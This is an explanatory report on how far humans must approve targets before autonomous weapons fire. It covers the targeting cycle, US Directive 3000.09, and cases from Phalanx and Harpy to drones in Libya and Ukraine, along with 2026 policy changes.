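# Military AI and human approval before autonomous weapons fire

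## How does a weapon come to be fired, and where can a human decide?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search sensor data for targets, recommend attacks and guide weapons. Tactical AI is the part used in a particular engagement to find, track, rank or attack targets. Some of it runs inside autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The US Department of Defense has had a policy on such weapons since 2012, and governments have discussed them at United Nations meetings since 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress.

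Much of the argument is about whether a person must decide before an autonomous weapon fires. Supporters of this requirement say a human decision protects civilians and is a moral minimum. Opponents reply that it takes time in combat, and that a person who approves a machine's proposal may add little to it. Both positions depend on when in an attack the person decides, because an attack has many steps, and a person can decide at one while software handles the rest.

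### From a sighting to a strike

Soldiers call this series of steps the targeting cycle, or the kill chain. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), a study of US military research funding, describes it as a sequence of intelligence analyses and decisions leading to a possible strike. A common version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, use it to show that a system can have a great deal of autonomy at one step and none at the next. The "target" step is better split into two, selecting a target and approving the attack, which makes seven steps.

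Suppose a truck-mounted rocket launcher is shelling a brigade from somewhere behind the front line. The brigade first has to find it, so analysts search drone video, satellite images, radar tracks and intercepted radio traffic for signs of a launcher. Software now does much of the initial search. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaConstellation, a product of the US company Palantir. Its vision models detect vehicles in images, and its language models search text for hostile actors and locations. Palantir says it alerts a person when the data meet conditions the user has set.

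Fixing the launcher means working out exactly where it is and confirming that two sightings are of the same truck. A person does this by comparing reports. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) gives an example of how an agent built on a large language model could do it instead. Such an agent plans its own steps, uses other software and sensors, and repeats the process until it reaches its goal. In the example, a radar measures a vehicle's speed at 45 miles per hour, while a camera tracker measures 38. Older software needs a hand-written rule for that pair of sensors. The agent could infer from the context that delay and viewing angle explain the difference, and that there is only one vehicle. If the evidence were still insufficient, it could send another drone to look without consulting an operator again.

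Then, as the launcher drives off, an operator has to follow it on a screen, or software has to follow it from frame to frame. Lundgren and Wood consider autonomy in tracking much less worrying than autonomy in finding targets, provided that a person identified the target first. Software that finds targets determines which trucks a person ever looks at, but tracking in this case begins after a person has looked at the truck.

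The next step is selection, in which the staff compare the launcher with other possible targets and propose a target and a weapon. Software can produce the ranking. According to Wood and colleagues, who rely mainly on journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, Israel's Lavender system scores people on data such as phone metadata, social media connections and changes of residence, and flags those with the highest scores for possible lethal action.

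Approval is the step at which a commander takes responsibility for the attack. The commander judges whether the truck really is a launcher, whether it is a lawful target, and how much harm the strike would do to people nearby. Software can also help with these judgments. Athena AI, an Australian tool used as the case study in *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022), marks people and objects that the operator may not attack.

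The next step is weapon release, when a crew member or drone operator gives the command that launches the weapon. Software can choose the moment, steer the missile, or give the release command itself. Analysts then study new images to assess whether the strike destroyed the launcher and whether to attack again, and software can do this too. A wrong assessment can restart the whole cycle and lead to a second strike on a wreck and the people who have gathered around it.

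A commander who decides only at the approval step relies on everything that was done before it. In the example, the screen shows one truck with the label "launcher" and a confidence score, but not the other trucks or the sensor reading that the software discarded. Davidovic argues that agents which take the initiative and interpret the evidence make human judgment ineffectual in the parts of the chain where they work. Davidovic infers this from how such agents operate, without measuring what commanders do with them, and concedes that it is unclear how far armed forces have got. It is clearer that they are moving towards using such agents. In June 2026, the Pentagon said that it was building a network of AI agents for commanders, with human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated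 Bloomberg story.

### Recommending, pursuing, choosing

People often confuse three kinds of system that do different jobs in this cycle. A decision-support system shows the launcher on a screen and recommends a strike, but nothing is fired until a person orders it. With a guided weapon, an operator picks out the launcher, and the missile locks on to it and keeps following if the truck drives off. An autonomous weapon selects the target itself. An operator sends it to a valley with a stored description of rocket launchers, and it attacks a truck that matches, possibly one that no person has seen.

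They also fail in different ways. A faulty recommendation leads to an attack only if a person accepts it, so much depends on whether that person checks it. A guided missile with a faulty seeker can miss the truck or veer to the one beside it. A wrong match by the autonomous weapon leads directly to an attack on the wrong truck. Wood and colleagues argue that decision-support systems that nominate targets let people offload a weighty moral judgment, whereas the worries about weapons with narrowly limited autonomy are mostly about whether they work reliably and predictably.

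The term "last-mile autonomy" covers both weapons that pursue a target already chosen for them and weapons that choose their own. Manufacturers use it for drones that can finish an attack on a chosen target after jamming has cut the radio link. Wood and colleagues also use it for missiles that make the final target selection themselves, within tight limits set by a person. Lundgren and Wood insist that machines execute processes and never make decisions in a morally or legally relevant sense, so "choose" means less here than it does for a person.

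### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected or approved. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets with no further human action. The official US terms are different. They come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive that the White House ordered the Pentagon to revise in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service matches the two vocabularies in this way:

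| Position of the person | US category | Who or what selects the target | What the person can do after activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the loop | Semi-autonomous | An operator | Varies; with a "fire and forget" missile, perhaps nothing |
| On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Step in and end the attack before damage becomes unacceptable |
| Out of the loop | Autonomous | The weapon | Nothing that the category guarantees |

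Formally, an operator-supervised weapon is a kind of autonomous weapon, so the main distinction is between semi-autonomous weapons and autonomous ones. It depends on whether the operator or the weapon selects the target, not on how sophisticated the software is. A human in the loop need not pull the trigger. In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may find potential targets, point them out to the operator, track them, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and guide the missile to its target, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage.

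The same drone can belong to either category, depending on the procedure a military adopts. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) reports that the US company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", while its chief executive described a procedure in which the operator makes the final decision on each target.

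The table omits software that only makes recommendations, because the directive does not apply to systems that are not weapon systems. An agent that drafts a plan of attack for a commander to approve is harder to classify, and Just Security urges the Pentagon to clarify this in its revision of the directive. US practice may also be moving from in the loop to on the loop. NDTV reported that the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, as revised in April 2026, describes a future change from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

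### Deciding before the weapon leaves

Even when the human is out of the loop, someone has decided to send the weapon. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Congressional Research Service explains as human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why the military will employ a weapon. The policy does not require manual control of each shot. Campaigners for "meaningful human control" want more than the policy requires, though their standard has no agreed definition.

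A person can set only a few simple limits in advance. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the United Nations group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons, lists the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. For the rocket launcher, an order might be to attack launchers of one model, in one valley, between two and four in the morning, at most three times.

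The more tightly an order limits the weapon's area and time, the more the commander is deciding on a specific target. If reconnaissance shows one launcher in an empty valley and the weapon has ten minutes, giving the order comes close to choosing that launcher. With an order that covers a province for a week, the commander approves only a description of a target and cannot know what will match it or who will be nearby.

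Under the experts' draft, a weapon can count as a lethal autonomous weapon even when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets. The expert group's 2026 definition, which Lundgren and Wood quote, covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In September 2026, 128 states agreed on a text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Turkey stated for the United Nations record that it does not read the text as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

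### The tanks that scatter

An advance approval can also stop matching the target while the weapon is in the air. Just Security describes a case in which aerial reconnaissance detects a formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a drone swarm to strike it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have split up to seek cover, which raises the question of whether the drones may hunt for them one by one.

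The approval looks sound at launch. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a single target or a "specific target group", and the Department of Defense gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of such a group. Neither a general class of targets nor a particular model of tank qualifies. In this case the commander picked these tanks, and the swarm's task is to pursue them.

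Whether the commander's selection still holds after the tanks scatter depends on whether anyone kept watching them. If a reconnaissance drone followed each tank to its hiding place, they are still the tanks the commander selected, and software in a semi-autonomous weapon may follow selected targets.

Now suppose that nobody watched the tanks after the sighting, and the swarm launched twenty minutes later. Tanks crossing country at 30 kilometres an hour could have gone 10 kilometres by then, so they could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres, and the flight time makes the circle larger. When the swarm finds a tank there, its sensors can establish only that the tank is the right model and in the right area, and a model of tank does not count as a specific target group. If a second formation of the same size and model is nearby, nobody approved half of the tanks that fit. The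 swarm is now identifying individual targets for engagement, which the directive defines as target selection. It is therefore operating as an autonomous weapon, although it launched as a semi-autonomous one and its hardware and orders have not changed.

One reasonable defence of the swarm is that the Department of Defense already accepts probability when classifying other weapons. A homing missile that locks on after launch counts as semi-autonomous if the tactics for its use "maximize the probability" that only selected targets are within reach of its seeker when the seeker switches on. Similarly, if good intelligence rules out any other tanks for 50 kilometres around, a tank in the circle almost certainly belongs to the formation. But the analogy weakens as the search area grows and the sighting gets older, and the directive sets no limit on either. Just Security calls the matter uncertain,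 though it adds that such a search would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original selection.

The commander's approval also depended on where the tanks were. The commander saw them in a particular place, say open farmland, and judged the risk to civilians there. *A method for ethical AI in Defence* gives the example of a vehicle driving through a town, where the assessment changes constantly with the vehicle's movement and its distance from protected people and objects. If a drone continuously follows a tank from the farmland to the wall of a clinic, it is still the same tank, but nobody has judged the risk to civilians of attacking it there. So the original approval covers a tank only if the drone has tracked it without a break and the surroundings still resemble those the commander judged.

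Under the directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits the commander intended must end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator. Under the draft of the GGE on LAWS, states should similarly ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention. The swarm would have to get input from an operator or break off, and if jamming makes contact impossible, the brigade loses its attack. A commander unwilling to accept that could approve a broader set of targets before launch, such as any tank of this model in this area for the next half hour. That is also a human decision, but it is a decision to use an autonomous weapon, and the Pentagon normally requires senior officials to approve an offensive weapon of that kind before anyone fields it.

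## Which weapons already attack without a human choosing each target?

Since about 1980, warships have carried weapons that can attack without a human choosing each target. The older weapons mostly defend ships or bases against missiles and aircraft, and their automatic modes are publicly known. The newer cases involve small drones that attack vehicles, buildings and soldiers, and it is often hard to find out whether a person or the software selected the target.

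### Air defences on automatic

The Phalanx, a fast-firing gun that US and allied warships use as a last defence against missiles, has an automatic mode in which nobody selects each target. One radar searches the sky around the ship, and a computer works out the speed and course of each object the radar detects. If an object is fast enough and heading closely enough towards the ship, a second radar tracks it and the gun fires. The crew sets these criteria, switches on the automatic mode and can order the gun to hold fire.

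The Phalanx gun identifies missiles only by how they appear and move on radar, so it sometimes misidentifies other objects as missiles. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal-coated strips used to divert incoming missiles. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, fired at the chaff, and some of the rounds hit the Missouri.

Aegis, the combat system on US cruisers and destroyers, defends a large area with long-range missiles. Its radar tracks aircraft and missiles, and the crew writes rules in advance that combine features such as speed, altitude and course. In the most automatic mode, the system launches at anything that fits the rules unless someone stops it. The crew can instead choose a mode in which a person orders each launch, and a key-operated switch can block all launches. Patriot, a US ground-based system, protects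 bases and cities. Its batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Like Aegis, it classifies what its radar detects, and in automatic mode it launches by itself while the crew watches and can veto.

In these modes, all three are what the Pentagon calls operator-supervised autonomous weapons. They stay close to what they protect, and the crew sees much of the data the computer uses. An incoming missile also has no civilian counterpart, but Aegis and Patriot can fire at aircraft too, in airspace that airliners use.

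### A radar hunter and a sentry gun

The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it with a warhead. It detects radar pulses and compares them with a stored list of enemy signals. A person decides where and when to send it and what the list contains. After launch, the Harpy attacks a radar that matches the list, and the person who launched it may not have known that radar existed.

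Just Security dates this ability to the early 1990s and says the Harpy is arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) dates the Harpy's deployment to the late 1980s. It treats the Harpy as a different regulatory problem from newer weapons, because a simple tracking function behaves predictably while a neural network may fail in unfamiliar surroundings. The Harpy is predictable in what it attacks, but a radar pulse does not show who is near the radar, so the commander has to judge the risk to them for the whole search area before launch.

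South Korea's SGR-A1 is a gun for use against people. Samsung Techwin and Korea University developed it for the Demilitarized Zone, the strip of land along the border with North Korea that almost nobody may enter. Its thermal camera and other sensors can detect a person up to about 4 kilometres away by day and 2 kilometres at night. The system treats anyone in the zone as an enemy and demands a spoken access code. If the person doesn't give a valid code, the options are an alarm, rubber bullets or live fire. A soldier can override the system and talk to the intruder through a microphone.

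Accounts differ on who orders the live fire. A 2008 report from California Polytechnic State University stated that either a soldier or the robot, in a fully automatic mode, could fire the gun. In 2010, responding to similar press reports, Samsung Techwin spokesman Huh Kwang-hak said the robots could not automatically fire at people or objects they detected. The project is so secret that even the number of guns at the border is unknown, and outsiders cannot tell whether a person has to fire them.

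### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2, a small loitering munition from the Turkish company STM, is the best-known disputed case. Libya's government used it in 2020 against Khalifa Haftar's retreating forces. In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts told the Security Council that drones had hunted down Haftar's convoys. The panel named the Kargu-2 as an example of a lethal autonomous weapon and said such weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator.

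Some analysts concluded from this that an autonomous weapon had attacked people, perhaps for the first time. According to Just Security, STM disputes this and says a human operator fully carries out the Kargu-2's precision strikes.

The headlines claimed more than the panel's wording supports. The same sentence also covered remotely piloted combat drones, and the panel did not identify a particular attack in which a Kargu-2 selected its own target, or anyone killed by one. The lack of a data connection does not settle the matter either, because a munition can fly without a link while searching for a target or while following one that an operator has already marked. STM has a commercial interest in the answer, and its description of how the product is meant to work is not evidence of how a crew in Libya used it.

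### Finishing an attack after the radio fails

In Ukraine, following a marked target is by far the better-documented use of AI. A pilot flies a small drone by its camera feed and marks a vehicle on the screen. The software looks for the same shape in each video frame and steers towards it. If jamming cuts the radio link, the drone carries on with the picture it already has. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) describes a November 2025 attack in which a Ukrainian drone lost its link and still hit what was probably a Russian tank. A person had selected the target, which makes the drone a semi-autonomous weapon.

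Both armies now do this routinely, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, an October 2026 overview. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* (2026), reported that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. It gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from a hundred strikes to a thousand or from several thousand to tens of thousands. A month earlier, according to UNN's *More than 70 artificial intelligence systems help the Defense Forces strike targets*, the ministry had set a goal of putting such technology on every Ukrainian drone at the front. It is still far from that goal. Salon finds no reliable estimates of how many drones have these functions, but infers from reports of their use that they make up a small percentage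 of the millions both sides have deployed.

Hit rates are even harder to find. The best recent evidence is a trial that the ministry held in September 2026 with Brave1, the government's defence innovation programme. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot kept both hands off the controls. Two hits in three attempts were enough to pass, and six of the seven companies passed.

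Three attempts are too few to show much about any one product. If a drone hits with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, it passes with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. A drone that hits half the time therefore has a 50 percent chance of passing, and one that hits 70 percent of the time has about a 78 percent chance. The combined results are somewhat more informative. If all seven products hit only half the time, six or more would pass in just one trial out of 16, so the typical product probably does better than that on a test range. The ministry mentions no jamming, decoys or civilian cars in its account.

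The main evidence of performance at the front is a manufacturer's claim. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a guidance module from $150 and says it raises hit rates two- to fivefold, Hindustan Times reports. A fivefold increase is possible only if at most one drone in five hit its target before. Such a low hit rate is plausible where jamming is heavy, but the claim includes no baseline hit rate.

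The ministry insists that people remain in charge, but its statement appears in two versions. In the ministry's own English text, a human decides to carry out a strike. In *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, an article by the Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET, the human decides to use the AI. A commander who sends a drone to search a valley on its own has decided to use the AI but has not selected the vehicle it will hit.

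In practice, a drone following a target can also end up searching for one. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* in September 2026 described an operator who guides a drone to the target's area, where the drone looks for the target and identifies it on its own. As with the scattered tanks, a drone that loses sight of a marked truck may then lock on to a different one. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* reported in June 2026 that drones in Ukraine were increasingly able to choose their own targets when jamming prevented human control.

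Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 quadcopter attack on airfields deep inside Russia, was close to the boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. According to Just Security, operators still selected the final groups of targets on their screens. The drones could correct their course after losing the signal and use computer vision to identify and prioritize targets. If an operator selected a particular row of parked bombers and the software chose which one to hit, the row would count as a specific target group and the drone would remain semi-autonomous. Parked aircraft suit this arrangement well because they are unlikely to scatter before the drone arrives.

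### One drone, two sets of permissions

With some weapons, a human selects each target only because the military or the manufacturer requires it. For example, operators of Anduril's Altius drones reportedly make the final decision on each target, but the 600 and 700 models can recognise and track targets by themselves and hunt as a coordinated group under a single operator. According to Just Security, they could plausibly count as autonomous weapons on these abilities alone.

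In simplified form, a drone's software finds an object, classifies it, tracks it and attacks it. To put a human in the loop, a programmer adds a step before the attack in which the drone waits for the operator's consent and keeps circling if no answer comes. To put a human on the loop, the programmer instead has the drone announce the attack and go ahead unless the operator objects. Without either step, the human is out of the loop. All three versions use the same camera, warhead and recognition model.

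A military can enforce the wait for human approval through software or by an order. A crew under pressure cannot turn on unattended attack if the software has no setting for it, but if the setting exists and an order forbids its use, a commander can lift the order during a battle. Just Security attributes the restriction on the Altius to both system design and operating procedure, but does not specify how much each contributes.

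Even software restrictions can change quickly. Hindustan Times reports that the YFQ-44A, an uncrewed US jet, switched between two companies' autonomy programs in mid-flight during tests. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that labels such as "human in the loop" describe a weapon poorly, because a loitering munition may switch between human-authorised and AI-run modes from one mission to the next. Such a label can still describe a particular mission if someone knows which mode the weapon was in.

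Armed forces have practical reasons to leave some of a weapon's abilities unused. An enemy might hack the weapon, or the weapon might react unexpectedly to its surroundings and attack the wrong thing. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, a US loitering munition, could pursue a selected target without a link to the operator, but operators still flew them until the final dive. Just Security knows of no report that the United States has deployed an offensive weapon that selects its own targets, but it also knows of no direct Pentagon denial.

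### Drones with no radio

Ukrainian military intelligence says that Russia has used the V2U, a drone the agency calls an autonomous loitering munition, in combat since February 2025. When the agency took one apart, it found a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer for robots and cameras that costs from $249, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Versions that Ukraine recovered in late 2025 no longer had the communications equipment that would suggest control by an operator, according to Salon. Without a radio, a drone cannot receive a person's approval before it attacks.

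The missing radio is good evidence that nobody approved the attack during the flight, but weaker evidence that the drone selected a target. A drone can also use a camera and a computer to compare the ground with stored images and fly to a building that someone chose beforehand. Investigators need the software to tell whether the drone or a person chose the target.

Ukrainian specialists believe that software picked the final target in a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. About six Molniya drones flew towards a petrol station without transmitting any radio signals, and one of them killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The New York Times, lists the evidence. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The computer was unencrypted, so the specialists could read the terrain images it used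 for navigation and the code for the kinds of object it was trained to attack. They believe that operators programmed the flight to the petrol station and that the target the software picked there was probably propane tanks. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts consider these the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop.

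Whether the drone chose its target depends on what counts as the target. If it was the petrol station, people selected it before launch and the software only decided which part to hit. Salon takes roughly this view and calls the attack a less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting than the V2U's. According to Hindustan Times, the operators designated an area, not a target, and left the drone to find something of a type it had learned to recognise. The size of that area matters, but neither outlet gives it. The drone is carrying out a human choice if it looks for tanks only on the station's forecourt, but it is choosing for itself if it would accept a tank several streets away.

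The deaths occurred because the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach to the propane tanks, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there. An operator who had only approved the tanks as the aim point would not have prevented this, but a pilot watching the video might have steered around the building.

Almost all of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, who represent one side in the war. Reporters from The New York Times photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model from the photographs. This independently supports the officials' account of the hardware, but not of the code. The city's defenders take the threat seriously and, according to Tom's Hardware, have propped up plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition.

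Ukraine has reportedly also used drones that attack without a human choosing each target, and did so before Russia. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a test near the town of Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, in which ten drones cut their own radio links, searched for targets and attacked Russian soldiers. Niles, in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, quotes a description of this mode: "Everything it sees will be killed." The account of the test comes from one person, the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. There was no video of the attack, but piloted drones that the company later sent to the area found two dead soldiers and a destroyed truck. On an active front, something else could have killed them. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has also said that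 in 2026 Ukraine tested drones in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza notes that nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

### What the operator did

The attacking side holds most of the records that could show what the operator did in a strike, such as the orders, settings and command log. When a drone flies without a communications link, some of these records are never created. Small Wars Journal warns that such attacks may leave few operator logs or video feeds, which makes violations of the law harder to verify and easier to deny. Witnesses on the ground cannot replace these records, because a drone chasing a truck that an operator marked can look identical to one that found the truck by itself.

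Of the attacks in Libya, near Chasiv Yar and in Zaporizhzhia, only the one near Chasiv Yar has been described by the side that launched the drones, and it has the least physical evidence. Zaporizhzhia has the most, but the drone's code, even if complete and authentic, would show only what the drone was able to attack. It would not show what the launch crew had seen of the petrol station, whether they expected civilians there, or what limits their commander had set. Investigators could read the code only because it was not encrypted, and Russia can encrypt it in the next batch.

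## Which government rules decide whether AI may be connected to weapons?

Governments write most of the rules on whether their own forces' weapons must wait for an operator's approval before firing. In the United States, the main rule is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy that defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It is an internal order, so the defence secretary can change it without a vote in Congress.

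The Pentagon first issued the directive on 21 November 2012 and revised it on 25 January 2023. Michael Horowitz, whose office handled the revision, told reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The directive makes some weapons harder to approve than others, but Horowitz said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

### From design to approval

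The Department of Defense's 2023 directive covers weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It excludes cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles and anything that is not a weapon system. Covered weapons must be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. The controls must make clear which actions are left to the operator and which the system will perform, and trained operators must have a clear procedure for switching functions off.

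Testers must then try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. If it uses AI, they must also confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly with new data. When engineers change the software later, testers check that the change has not weakened the safety features. The aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The directive gives no number for "acceptable", so the people who approve the weapon have to decide what level is acceptable.

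Lawyers review every weapon the directive covers. Most autonomous weapons also need a senior review before formal development and another before operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking US military officer, must approve the weapon both times. The third approval must come from the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and from the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before operational use.

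Before development, the officials mostly examine designs and plans. They check, for example, that the weapon's targeting logic accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they require tests showing how the weapon performs, a demonstration that crews can exercise judgment with it, and ongoing monitoring for changes that could make it fail.

An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. For example, retraining a drone approved to attack tanks so that it also attacks supply trucks would probably require a new review because it adds a new set of targets. Making its tank detector more accurate probably would not, although that change can also introduce new errors.

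### Weapons that skip the senior review

The directive exempts four groups of weapons. Applied to typical systems, the exemptions work out like this:

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missile that homes in on a launcher an operator selected | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Ship's gun firing automatically at incoming missiles while the crew can stop it | No | It defends a crewed platform under supervision |
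| Supervised gun that protects an uncrewed boat from attacking drones | No | It defends a deployed uncrewed vessel under supervision |
| Jammer that picks out radars and disrupts them | No | Its force is non-lethal and non-kinetic, and its targets are equipment |
| Loitering munition that searches for radars and destroys them | Yes | It selects targets itself and is not a local defence |
| Sentry gun that can fire at people by itself | Yes | Its targets are people |

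A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs the review unless its autonomous mode falls under one of the exemptions. The requirement depends on how the military intends to use the weapon. Anduril's Altius drones may be able to find targets by themselves, but they don't need the review if the military doesn't intend them to attack in any mode without an operator choosing the target. Under the directive, a US commander who later wants them to attack without that choice must first get specific approval. A commander who lifted the restriction during a battle without that approval would be breaking Pentagon policy, even if the software allowed it.

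The military service that wants a weapon makes the first judgment about its category. A working group of officials from across the Pentagon advises on whether a weapon needs senior review, but only when a service or another eligible body asks. The acquisition rules must require a written record of any decision that a weapon is exempt.

Defences against drones will often be exempt, because drones are equipment and their attacks leave little time to respond. The main checks before their use are the ordinary safety and legal reviews, both of which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth shortened in September 2026. Lawyers should now finish their review within 10 days of getting the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. A military service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change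 creates a new risk. Hegseth did not change the rules for operating these weapons.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials involved in the senior reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive those reviews. The waiver does not cover the separate requirements for testing, legal review and human judgment. But the directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts, so one of these officials and the deputy secretary can together field an autonomous weapon without the usual approvals.

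The law requires the Pentagon to inform Congress, although the directive does not. The defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires notice within 30 days of any change to the directive. The 2025 act requires regular reports on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys, and the 2026 act added notice of waivers.

### "Always in the loop"

Officials often describe the directive as if it required a human in the loop. In 2026 a Defense Department official told the news outlet NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

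The directive does not contain the phrase "in the loop" or a general rule that a human must be in the loop. Much of the text explains how to get approval for weapons that attack without further input from an operator. Almost no weapons would need the senior review if a person had to select every target.

In 2012 the definition referred to "further intervention by a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it at the time. The 2023 version dropped the word "human", but the change may matter less than it seems because the glossary defines an operator as a person. A bill in the U.S. Congress, S. 4697, would use "human operator" in a legal definition of semi-autonomous weapons. The bill would settle who selects the targets of those weapons, but not whether the military may use autonomous ones.

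The officials may mean only that a person always decides to send the weapon. They may also be describing current practice, which could change under the existing directive as soon as three senior officials approved an offensive weapon that selects its own targets.

The Pentagon also said, in a statement NDTV carried in June 2026, that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot do select and strike targets autonomously in their automatic modes, so the statement can be true only if "AI" excludes their older, rule-based software.

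### The order to rewrite

President Trump's national security memorandum of 5 June 2026, known as NSPM-11, ordered a revision of the directive. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and requires annual reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, and some of the new rules may stay secret.

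The memorandum gives little guidance on the human role. The new directive must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it must fit a broader policy of adopting AI faster and removing unnecessary barriers to its use. Commanders remain accountable, and AI systems must be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A weapon could meet that definition if a person watches it and can press a stop button, even if that person approves no targets. A supervised semi-autonomous weapon could also meet it, and the memorandum contains no preference between the two.

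NSPM-11 also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed in 2024. According to Toh (2025) in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, the guidance under that memorandum called for cost-benefit assessments, an independent reviewing authority and whistleblower mechanisms. The guidance also gave agencies sweeping discretion to waive those safeguards, so it is hard to know how much protection the rescission removed.

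Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS that taking people out of the kill chain would make it easier to kill and to go to war. Horowitz, who had led the 2023 revision, was less worried about the rewrite and trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. Commanders have good reason to reject weapons that hit the wrong things. But a weapon that reliably follows its designers' specification can still attack a truck that a person would have spared, if the specification does not cover the case.

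In April, two months before the memorandum, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the official guide to how US forces decide what to attack. Bloomberg reviewed the new edition, which is unclassified but unpublished; the public can read only the outdated 2018 edition. According to NDTV, the passage on AI that initiates actions is in a new chapter on the future, which also suggests that the speed of war and enemies' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". The chapter warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but the doctrine does not provide them.

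The chapter describes a possible future and does not authorise any weapon, so a new autonomous weapon would still have to go through Directive 3000.09. But doctrine influences what the services train for and ask industry to build. If officers plan around attacks that AI initiates, they will have a practical reason to request approval for weapons that can carry them out.

### A command for autonomous warfare

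On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to bring drones and other robotic systems into use across the armed forces. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that he wants to move decisions and money closer to frontline units and plans to test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat.

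The directive leaves room for dispute over whether a combat test requires the second senior review. That review must happen before "fielding", which the directive defines as operational use, as distinct from testing, exercises and experiments. A drone that attacks real enemy soldiers is surely in operational use, even if its commander also collects test data. But the people running the programme could call the attack an experiment and argue that the second review is not yet due. The new directive would be a good place to rule out that argument.

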